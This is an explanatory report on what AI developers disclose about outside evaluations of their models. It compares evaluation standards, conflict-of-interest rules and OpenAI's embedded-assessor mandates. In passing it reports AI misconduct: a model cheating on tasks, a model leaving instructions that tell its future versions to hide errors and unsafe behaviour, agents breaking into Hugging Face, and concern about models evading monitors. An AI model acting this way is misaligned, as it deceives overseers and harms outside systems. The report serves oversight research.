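# What AI developers disclose about third-party evaluations of their models

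## What a third-party evaluation is and what its readers need to know

A third-party evaluation is a test or review of an AI model, or of a developer's safety work, by an organisation that the developer does not own or run. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta test their own models before releasing them. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, objected at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside testing is meant to answer that objection, and developers now often mention it when they release a model, in anything from a sentence to several pages. The value of such a mention depends on what the outsiders were meant to find out, which version of the model they had, what they could do with it, who could edit their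 report, and what the developer did about the findings.

### Who takes part

The developer holds the model, so before release nobody outside can test it without the developer's agreement. The evaluator is the outside organisation that does the testing (OpenAI prefers the word "assessor"). Many evaluators are nonprofits or small specialist firms. METR measures how long a task a model can complete by itself; Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions; SecureBio tests knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that there are a few dozen evaluators worldwide (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). Some evaluators take money from the companies whose models they test. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025),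 the company offers to pay all of its assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result.

Governments take part in third-party evaluation through their own institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both of which work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members, including Kenya, Singapore, Japan and the European Union. An institute's work can closely resemble a private evaluator's. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, in July 2025. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version and found two new security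 flaws.

### What an evaluator has in front of it

One model name can refer to several versions. During training, a developer saves successive versions called checkpoints, and two checkpoints a few weeks apart can differ in ability and behavior. Developers also add safeguards to stop the model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse or using separate programs called classifiers to block certain requests. They can give testers a version with these safeguards reduced or removed. OpenAI uses the term "helpful-only" for a model that answers any request, including harmful ones. Readers need to know which version was tested to interpret the results. If a safeguarded model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester learns something about its refusals but almost nothing about whether it could give the explanation without safeguards.

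Elicitation is the work testers do to get the best performance a model is capable of. A model that fails a task in an ordinary chat may succeed with better prompts, a way to run code, more attempts or extra training on similar tasks. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did too little to elicit it, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

Readers also need to know the deployment path, the route by which people or programs reach the model: a consumer app, an interface for programmers (an API), a restricted-access programme, or use by the developer's own staff. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a router that sends each question either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model, with smaller versions taking over once a user reaches a usage limit. The API gives direct access to the reasoning model. An evaluator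 who tests the reasoning model through the API is therefore testing a model that app users reach only when the router chooses it.

A system card, which some developers call a model card or model report, is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, risks and tests. Most readers will come across outside evaluations there. NPR found that system cards can give little detail about how the testers reached their results.

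### Four kinds of engagement

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. Some confirm the developer's own work, others test the same safety claims by different methods, and others supply expertise or staff the developer lacks. Readers of a disclosure will find it more useful to sort assessments by the evidence the outsiders saw, which gives four kinds of engagement.

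The most familiar kind of third-party evaluation is a capability or safeguard test before release, in which the evaluator runs the model and observes what it does. A capability test measures how much the model could do for someone who got past its protections, while a safeguard test checks whether the protections hold. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside groups early checkpoints, and those working on cybersecurity and biology tested the model both with and without safety measures. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, to look for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also counts a lighter exercise as third-party assessment, in which subject experts try their own scenarios on a model and return scores in a survey. OpenAI then uses those scores in its own assessment, so the result is not an independent conclusion.

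An evaluator who reviews a developer's own methods may never run the model. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, the worry was that a malicious user might retrain it to be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did that retraining itself to see how dangerous the model could become, and asked outsiders to criticise the procedure over several weeks. It asked for a review because few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure to repeat the experiment. That seems fair, and the reviewers' comments did change the procedure. But the Frontier Model Forum concedes that reviewers who can spot a badly designed test still cannot see errors that appear only when somebody runs it.

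An investigation after an incident uses logs and interviews to find out what the system did and why the developer's controls failed to stop it. A 2026 example is the inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that three outside researchers had two days on site at first and six in total. Such an inquiry can establish a good deal about one failure, but it doesn't assess the model as a whole.

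In an embedded assessment, outside staff work inside the developer's premises or systems for weeks or months, and may see training data, monitoring records and unreleased models. One reason to use it is that testing before release has limits. After evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) was somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour, such as cheating on tasks, was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught it. But METR worried that a later model might seem better behaved because training had made it better at evading the monitors. It called that possibility "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because checking it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

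### An invented example

Suppose a developer releases a model in June and writes in the system card, "An outside laboratory tested the model before release and found no serious risk."

In this invented case, the developer gave the laboratory a checkpoint from April and then trained the model for seven more weeks, which made it better at long tasks. The laboratory had three days to test the checkpoint through a chat window, with no means of running code or searching the web. The developer had asked it only whether the model helps a person with no training in biology to grow one particular, well-known pathogen. The laboratory made 100 attempts and got no useful help. On the last afternoon, the model started to give sound advice on a second pathogen, but time ran out before anyone could see how far the advice went. The laboratory included a paragraph about this in its draft report, and the developer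 cut it as confidential.

The sentence in the system card is still true. An outside laboratory tested a model with the same name in April, before the June release, and found no serious risk within the question it had to answer. But a reader who assumes that competent outsiders thoroughly examined the released product is wrong on nearly every point, and each mistake concerns something the developer could have disclosed.

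The first omission is the mandate, meaning the question the evaluator was asked and the terms of its work, including who paid. Readers can't interpret "no serious risk" without knowing that question. Real findings can be just as narrow. On GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence of "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the tested baselines". The baselines were recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints, so the finding doesn't establish how risky those models were, and it has no bearing on biological risk.

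The April checkpoint and the chat window belong in a scope statement, the published account of which models, versions, settings and deployment paths the evaluation covered. Access is a separate item, because an evaluator can have the right model but too little time, or too few tools, to learn much from it. SecureBio agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, but according to NPR got four. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows how much a few extra days can matter. CAISI at first judged the two flaws useless to an attacker. On further analysis, its team combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and OpenAI reports that the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. If CAISI had stopped at its first judgement, it would have reported a quite different result in good faith.

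Readers need to know whether the developer had the right to block any of an evaluation's conclusions, on what grounds, and whether it used that right. Developers have legitimate reasons to review a report before publication, since it may contain trade secrets or instructions for misuse. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry ministry, advises evaluators to withhold dangerous test questions, methods for defeating safeguards, and test sets that would lose their value if they leaked into the training data of later models. METR thinks it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive information, and says that OpenAI's review of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report changed no conclusion. METR also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information.

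A limitations summary sets out what the evaluation could not test or establish, and how that affects its conclusions. The effect on the conclusions often needs explaining. In the example of the 100 failed attempts, if the model would give useful help 3 times in 100, the chance of seeing no success in 100 independent attempts would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. The laboratory's result is therefore only just compatible with a model that helps a determined user about once in every 33 tries. ISED similarly notes that a score of 83 correct answers out of 100 is better read as a range from 74% to 89%.

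Readers also need to know how the evaluation affected the release decision. An evaluator can test a model for two months, find something alarming and publish all of it, and the developer can then delay the model, restrict it, add a safeguard or release it unchanged. Usually only the developer can report which it did. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reported which of the reviewers' recommendations it adopted and why it did not adopt the others.

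ISED's minimum list has much in common with these six items. ISED asks evaluators to report the intent of the evaluation, the method, the model's version and settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. The list leaves out control over publication and the effect on release, which is understandable because the guidance is for evaluators and both are largely up to the developer.

A fuller version of the invented disclosure would fit in a paragraph:

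> In April a laboratory spent three days testing a checkpoint seven weeks older than the released model, using a chat window without tools. We asked it to test only whether the model helps an untrained person grow one named pathogen. In 100 attempts the laboratory saw no useful help. We removed one paragraph of its report, which discussed a second pathogen that it had no time to examine. The laboratory does not consider its result evidence about the released model. We made no changes in response and released the model on the planned date.

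The longer version reveals no trade secrets or recipes. One reason developers prefer the short version may be that it is much more reassuring.

### From GPT-4 to the summer of 2026

The system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023 is an early precedent, and in it OpenAI was more candid than the invented developer. The card explains that OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, early access to several versions of the model to test whether it could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC's testers connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, and tried it on tasks such as a phishing attack on a particular person and setting up a language model on a new server. In preliminary experiments, they found the versions they had "ineffective at the autonomous replication task". The card states that ARC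 could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and "did not have access to the final version of the model that we deployed", which had a longer context length and in some cases solved problems better. It adds that ARC would need to fine-tune and test that final version "before a reliable judgement" was possible. The passage covers the mandate, the version, part of the access and the limitations, but leaves out how long ARC had, who approved the account of its work, and whether the result affected the release.

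Third-party evaluation became an urgent subject in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions afterwards, including one about an Australian government website. These were real systems belonging to other people, and the public knew what had happened largely from the companies involved. Anthropic soon pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi, recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same on 12 September. At the end of that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document that includes a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

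OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors in November, and safety researchers immediately complained that the assessors' access was much more limited than an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Independent evaluations more generally have the beginnings of a standard in AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted.

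## The voluntary standards for reporting an evaluation's terms

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is a standard of about 19 pages from the AI Evaluator Forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the Forum's founding members as METR, SecureBio, Transluce, RAND, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Evaluators therefore wrote the standard, largely for their own use. The same paper says the European AI Office endorsed key provisions. Conrad Stosz, AEF-1's first named author, chairs the Forum and is head of governance at Transluce, a nonprofit research group. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites version 1 of the standard, dated 4 December 2025.

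*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes the AEF-1 standard as a test of whether a particular evaluation met minimum conditions of access, resources, analytic autonomy and openness about methods. The same organisation can therefore meet the standard in one evaluation and fail it in the next, depending on what each developer agreed to.

### What AEF-1 requires

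AEF-1 sets a minimum and an ideal level of access for evaluators. The minimum, as Adan and colleagues summarize it, is open-ended query access, which means evaluators can put their own questions to the model and see the answers. The ideal is access to the model's internals, meaning its weights and the computations that produce each answer. According to earlier research that Adan and colleagues cite, evaluators who see only a model's inputs and outputs cannot rigorously test many properties relevant to safety, however well they design their tests. Evaluators with the minimum access may therefore be unable to answer the question a reader most wants answered.

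The evaluator must also have enough computing power for iterative and exploratory testing, and enough time for a thorough assessment. Iterative testing takes many more runs than one pass through a fixed list of questions, because a tester who gets a surprising answer needs to change the prompt, give the model another tool and try again. The hypothetical laboratory in the previous section, which ran out of time just as the model began to give sound advice on a second pathogen, could hardly claim to have met this condition. How much time and computing power is enough depends on the question, and in practice the evaluator makes that judgement.

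*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which attacks the standard, quotes its rule on independence from section 2.2: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is normally the developer. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Its more specific questions include whether a competitor of the developer holds equity in the evaluator, and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator with a conflict under section 2.4 can still comply by disclosing it, whereas control by the developer breaches the standard.

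AEF-1 treats control of the findings as part of "analytic autonomy", under which the evaluator should have authority over the evaluation's scope, its methods and the presentation of its results. This goes further than a right to publish, because an evaluator that can publish freely but may study only the question the developer chose lacks autonomy over scope.

The evaluator then has to publish its methods and results in enough detail for readers to interpret them, with exceptions for sensitive information. The report should also include the conflicts of interest, as in ISED's minimum list.

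### Who has adopted it, and who checks

In September 2026 the Forum named three early adopters of the standard, citing Transluce's evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 and SecureBio's published principles. Their use of the standard shows that working evaluators find it acceptable, but because all three organisations are founding members of the Forum, it is weaker evidence that the standard has spread.

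Evaluators report their own compliance, and nobody else appears to check it. METR has published its answers to AEF-1's checklist with its reports, and SecureBio explains in prose how it meets each part. The Forum treats enforcement as work still to be done, and others have proposed institutions to do it. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues for a body to accredit and fund evaluators because, it says, safety claims about AI now rest entirely on companies' own tests or on "company-selected vendors". "Entirely" looks too strong, given the work of the government institutes, but they also need developers' consent to test models before release.

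A self-completed checklist is still useful because it commits a named organisation to definite answers that outsiders can compare with the public record. Bak-Coleman's criticisms draw on such answers.

### How SecureBio claims to meet it

SecureBio helped write the AEF-1 standard. Its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* discusses the standard under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, methods and results, and sensitive information.

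SecureBio tests versions as close as possible to the one the developer will deploy, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also requests a version without safety filters or safety training. This minimum condition is weaker than it sounds, because SecureBio can still report an evaluation if the developer refuses the access it asks for. But its principles require it to publish which configurations it had and for how long. Its public report must also explain where access was too limited to judge some aspect of the model, and how that probably affected its view of the risk. These disclosures tell readers about refusals and about shortfalls like the missing day with GPT-6 Astra.

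SecureBio asks some for-profit companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others. It discloses which arrangement applied in every public report. It never accepts money that depends on the result, and it gives no developer organisational or financial control over its work.

Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal, but they have no authority to remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio itself withholds material that could help someone do harm. It identifies this material by using a refusal set called BioTIER, by consulting academics, civil society groups and governments, or both. It promises to tell readers whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions. This helps most when the redacted material is evidence, because readers who can't see it can still learn whether the conclusions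 relied on it.

Several of SecureBio's practices go beyond AEF-1, and most of them protect its test questions. It keeps a holdout set, a group of tasks that no outside organisation sees, and regularly compares each model's score on those tasks with its score on the rest. A model that does much better on the tasks SecureBio has shared may have been trained on them. SecureBio also puts canary strings (distinctive runs of characters) into its test files, so that a search for the string can reveal a leak. It bars developers from training on its tests, withholds the solutions to its private tasks, and gives developers only summary scores, so that nobody can tune a model to particular questions. This secrecy makes it hard for a developer to find out whether a surprising score reflects the model or a badly marked task. SecureBio partly addresses this problem by publishing corrections when it finds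 errors.

SecureBio also promises to publish its own report or statement alongside the developer's "where public disclosure is appropriate", so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Elsewhere it writes of publishing independently when that is "necessary and helpful". In both cases SecureBio decides whether to publish. That is better than the developer deciding, but readers can't infer much from the absence of a SecureBio report.

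### The open letter on embedded evaluators

On 18 September 2026, six days after Altman's pledge to embed outside evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio. The letter's demands are mostly on companies, whereas AEF-1 mostly concerns evaluators, who fill in its checklist. The letter also extends well beyond models, calling for embedded evaluators to assess serious incidents and a company's training, deployment, oversight and safeguards, as well as its systems.

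The first of the letter's five conditions is independence. Companies should rely on evaluators that keep full editorial control and that disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or give it any payment or reward that depends on its findings. The letter goes further than AEF-1's section 2.2 by ruling out other significant business and by ruling out ownership by frontier AI companies generally, including competitors of the one under evaluation.

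The letter's second condition has no obvious counterpart in AEF-1. It calls for each company to embed several evaluation organisations with expertise in different risks, and to let them tell the public where they disagree with each other and with the company's employees. A single evaluator's report can make a question seem settled. If two evaluators reach different conclusions from the same monitoring records, readers learn how much those conclusions depend on judgement.

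The letter's third condition is that evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies should limit their non-disclosure agreements to permit this, and allow public release of findings and evidence "subject only to a time-limited redaction process". The letter accepts five grounds for redaction: intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. It also says evaluators should be able to talk to the company's board promptly and without a filter. This matters when a finding is urgent, because a public report may take months and the people who could stop a release might otherwise hear of the problem only through the managers responsible for it.

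The fourth condition is that a company should not retaliate against an evaluator for choosing reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions. The letter mentions funding arrangements that give evaluators confidence that the money will continue after an unfavorable report, and protection against retaliatory lawsuits.

The letter's last term, access, differs most from AEF-1, which sets open-ended queries as the minimum. Under the letter, embedded evaluators should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees. This includes the systems, data, tools and physical spaces available to senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and candid one-to-one conversations with relevant employees. The only exceptions are for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

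OpenAI's embedded programme of November 2026 falls well short of this. In an NPR story, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI's claim that no standards for embedded evaluation exist is correct if a standard means something the industry has agreed to, and the letter describes its own list as incomplete. But the Forum's proposal had been public for two months by then.

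### The developers' documents

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, published its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* in August 2025, about four months before the December version of AEF-1, the evaluators' standard. The report gives three purposes for outside assessment, which it calls confirmation (of the developer's own results), robustness (a test of the same claims by other methods) and supplementation (of the developer's expertise or capacity).

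All three start from the developer's own work. According to the report, a developer's internal teams assess risk by first measuring what the model can do, then examining whether its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can support either stage. This arrangement has practical advantages, since the developer's staff know the model best and an outsider who tries to replicate or challenge a specific claim gives the developer something it can act on before release. But a risk the developer never thought to make a claim about may get no outside attention unless the supplementary experts raise it.

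The three functions help a reader interpret an outside test mentioned in a system card. Suppose a developer's internal biology test has a flaw that makes every model look weak. An evaluator who reruns that test to confirm the score will reproduce the flaw, but one who uses a different test may catch it. Both evaluations would appear in the system card as third-party assessment.

The report describes practices among member companies, and its executive summary twice limits them to "appropriate" cases. It is more a description of how developers use outsiders than a rule about when they must. The Frontier Model Forum nevertheless urged the US standards agency NIST, in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), to draw on the report's three functions in a planned standard for testing and evaluating AI.

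On 29 May 2026, OpenAI published its own guidance, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*. It is mainly about whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. According to the playbook, many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot and posed questions as a user would. That approach no longer suits models that run code, use tools and work for hours, because the results depend heavily on the setup around the model. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* summarises what an assessment should disclose under the playbook: the system tested, its tools and harness (the software that runs the model through the tasks), the elicitation methods, the resources available, and the checks on the results.

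Each item on that list can change a finding. An agent may fail a task only because it used up its allowance of computing power. A check on the results, such as reading the records of failed attempts, can reveal that the harness crashed and the model never had a fair try. On these points the developers' guidance is at least as exacting as the evaluators'. But OpenAI's summary covers only the test and leaves out the relationship between the two organisations, such as who paid, who chose the question or who could edit the report.

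OpenAI came closer to addressing those matters in September 2026, when it announced that outsiders would evaluate its models throughout development and after release. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, the accompanying principles call for clearly defined questions that both sides agree on, proportionate access, transparent methods, competent and independent evaluators, and responsible publication that protects confidential information. Access must respect legal, security and intellectual-property constraints.

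The main disagreement with the Forum's letter is over the word "proportionate". Developers have a reasonable case for proportionate access. Giving more people access to unreleased weights or the details of a safeguard increases the risk of theft and mistakes, and the letter calls for several organisations inside each company. An evaluator testing whether a classifier blocks questions about pathogens also has little need for the company's financial plans. But an evaluator investigating whether a company has missed something can't easily specify in advance which documents it needs, and under a rule of proportionate access the company judges the request.

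"Agreed" questions raise a similar difficulty for AEF-1's autonomy over scope. Requiring agreement lets the developer veto a question, so the evaluator's autonomy begins only after the developer has decided whether to allow it. The evaluator can still answer a negotiated question independently.

The documents compare as follows on the items a reader needs.

| | AEF-1 | SecureBio's principles | AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Frontier Model Forum and OpenAI |
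|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Evaluator has autonomy over scope | Evaluator chooses the methods and may modify or decline a test | Systems, serious incidents and company practices | Confirm, retest or supplement the developer's work (Frontier Model Forum); agreed questions (OpenAI) |
| Scope | Transparent methods and results | Disclose configurations, tools and settings | Several evaluators across priority risks | Disclose the system, tools and harness (OpenAI) |
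| Access | Open-ended queries at least, internals ideally; enough compute and time | Request near-final versions and versions without safeguards | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | Proportionate, within legal, security and property limits (OpenAI) |
| Conflicts | No control by the developer; disclose potential conflicts | No payment that depends on results; disclose funding | No ownership, governance or other significant business; no payment that depends on findings | Competent and independent evaluators (OpenAI) |
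| Publication | Evaluator controls presentation | Evaluator's own report; developer may flag business secrets | Public release after time-limited redaction on five grounds | Responsible publication that protects confidential information (OpenAI) |
| Limitations | Transparency about methods | State where access fell short and whether redactions affect conclusions | Disclose access, terms and disagreements | Disclose resources and checks on results (OpenAI) |
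| Effect on decisions | Not among the conditions that Adan and colleagues list | No provision | Direct line to the board, with no duty to act | Support for the developer's own risk assessment (Frontier Model Forum) |

The bottom row has the least in it. The letter can bring a finding to the board's attention, but it includes no request that the company publish what the board did next.

### Criticism of the conflict-of-interest rules

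Bak-Coleman published a critique of AEF-1 in December 2026. His general complaint is that the Forum ignored what other fields know about conflicts of interest. He counts 39 references in the standard, nearly all of them specific to AI and about a third of them self-citations. He also contrasts its 19 pages with the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' conflict-of-interest policy, which takes about one page. That comparison is a little unfair, since AEF-1 also covers access, methods and publication, but his specific objections are better.

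Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who leaves an AI company and gives his shares to his sister. A charity then funds his new evaluation organisation, and the charity's donor is an investor in the company. During the evaluation, the company offers him a job. The evaluator also worries that the company won't invite him again if his report is harsh. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of this.

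The word "specific" matters because section 2.4 also contains a general duty to disclose potential conflicts. A job offer from the company under evaluation is plainly a potential conflict, and on an honest reading the sister's shares are too. But a general duty lets the conflicted person decide what counts, which is why disclosure forms include specific questions. His objections are best read as objections to the questions.

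The checklist's wording on employment supports him. Its question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no, and so can someone who finished a consulting contract with it or is waiting for a job offer. Under the journal PNAS's policy, by comparison, an interest is relevant if it arose within the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

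Bak-Coleman gives three cases. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and is listed as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card, later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated GPT-4o. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his earlier job. One evaluator on METR's assessment of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research was in talks with Anthropic about a job, while the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

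In the Anthropic case, Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks although the checklist's question did not require it. This suggests that the general duty can work when the evaluator is conscientious. It also shows that the question could easily be improved. A recency rule would put little burden on the field, because it would require disclosure without barring anyone, and evaluators could still hire people who learned the work inside AI companies.

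Section 2.2 forbids control by the developer under evaluation but doesn't mention control by a competitor, which might profit from a harsh report. Section 2.4 does require disclosure of a competitor's equity stake. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. He adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. For contrast, he cites the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which let a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. In its letter, the Forum had already partly closed this gap by objecting to ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, but it is unclear whether a minority investment counts as ownership.

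Donors' financial interests are harder to cover. Bak-Coleman objects that the people who fund evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and he argued in an earlier post that billionaires and their foundations tie many of the Forum's members to the industry. A donor is neither the developer nor a member of the evaluation staff, so section 2.2 and the question about employment don't cover a donor's shareholdings. The general duty might cover them, but an evaluator may not know what its donors own. The letter doesn't mention donors' investments either. SecureBio promises to disclose funding and other potential conflicts, which would cover a donor's stake only if SecureBio knew of it and thought it relevant.

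Donations are also the main alternative to taking money from developers. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It does accept access and tokens (free use of the models) from the companies, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator that refuses payment may therefore still want things that only the developer can provide.

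A developer could also use this kind of access to put pressure on evaluators. It can decline to invite back an evaluator whose report it dislikes, and an evaluator that expects this may soften its conclusions without being asked. NPR describes evaluators as facing a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this pressure, and he is probably right, because the standard describes the conditions of one evaluation and the pressure comes from the prospect of the next. The letter's condition on retaliation comes closer to addressing it, since refusing future access to punish an unflattering report would ordinarily count as retaliation. But the letter spells out protections only for lawsuits and funding, and a company can always give another reason for choosing someone else.

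Adan and colleagues make a similar point. They note that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator with enough access for the standard to apply. They developed their own framework to assess whether an evaluator can choose its targets, publish without restriction, continue across successive models and test aggressively without endangering its access, and applied it to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access behind them never achieved more than partial independence. The study distinguishes grants that are secure for a fixed period from credits that a provider can withdraw at will. By that measure, free tokens are the less secure kind of support. Few of these projects resemble METR's work inside Anthropic, so the finding applies to it only loosely, but both depend on a provider's continuing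 goodwill.

Bak-Coleman reports that, after his first post, people involved in the project contacted him and pointed to AEF-1 as their guidelines on independence. This is the closest thing to a reply from the Forum's side that he reports, and it came before this criticism. It answers a charge that evaluators have no rules, but not the charge that the rules have gaps.

Revising the checklist could fix the questions about past jobs and competitors. Addressing evaluators' dependence on future access would require changing who selects and pays them. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse for this purpose. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a system modeled on TÜV, the German inspection bodies that began with steam boilers. Evaluators with an assured income would have less to fear from displeasing a developer,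 but they would still need the developer to give them access.

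## What the evaluator is asked to do, and who can refuse a test

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test a model must also agree on a mandate with the developer. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced the mandates for its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These mandates are a good case because some of the assessors also published accounts of the terms, and one has since complained about the terms.

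### What a published mandate should contain

Readers need the exact wording of the question, because a developer can ask an evaluator an open question or ask it to check a claim. In 2025 OpenAI described its work with independent laboratories as open-ended testing, in which the outside team applied its own methods to a subject such as offensive hacking and arrived at its own claim. Under Apollo Research's embedded mandate, by contrast, Apollo starts from four claims about OpenAI's models and tries to find out whether they are true. A claim gives the evaluator something definite to refute, while an open question leaves more room to find a problem that nobody at the company had thought of.

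The mandate should also identify who chose the question, so that readers can allow for that party's biases. A developer's staff know a great deal about where a model is likely to fail, but they tend to worry about risks they have already worked on, and a company under pressure has a motive to pick a question on which it expects its model to do well. Evaluators also favour familiar subjects, so an organisation that studies scheming will usually propose to test for it.

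Payment includes fees and help in kind, such as computing power and equipment. The main audience shapes the work. An evaluator working for the developer's engineers will look for faults they can fix, and may never write down the overall judgement that the public wants. The duration should be given with dates, so readers can work out which models existed at the time and whether the evaluator could have followed up an unexpected result that came late.

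If the developer decides whether to grant each of the evaluator's requests for more access, the evaluator's mandate can become narrower in practice than the published version.

### OpenAI's four mandates

All four mandates cover alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) and the safeguards on models during training and internal use. METR's mandate concerns a reinforcement learning run, a period of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The main terms appear in OpenAI's text, which Zvi quotes at length, and in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

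| Assessor | Question | Length | Access | Payment | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and would safeguards detect it? | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and results, monitoring systems, approved staff | OpenAI's general practice is to offer payment | The public, through two reports |
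| METR | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures OpenAI may have missed? | A first phase; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope | Checkpoints, training and evaluation records, and monitoring records from that run | METR's policy is to accept no payment for evaluations | The public, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment evaluations? | Six weeks from early December; about eight more intended for early 2027 | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, transcripts, safety documents | None; OpenAI covers computing and provides devices and workspace | OpenAI and the public |
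| Goodfire | What is going wrong inside models during training, and how can OpenAI correct it? | A continuing collaboration | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's general practice is to offer payment | OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI generally offers payment, but that doesn't establish whether Apollo or Goodfire took a fee this time, so a mandate should state the payment arrangement for each engagement. Transluce states its arrangement clearly.

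### Apollo's four claims about subversion

Apollo uses "subversion" for attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. The worry has some basis in an earlier OpenAI finding about GPT-5.6 Sol, reported in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. During training, the model began to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

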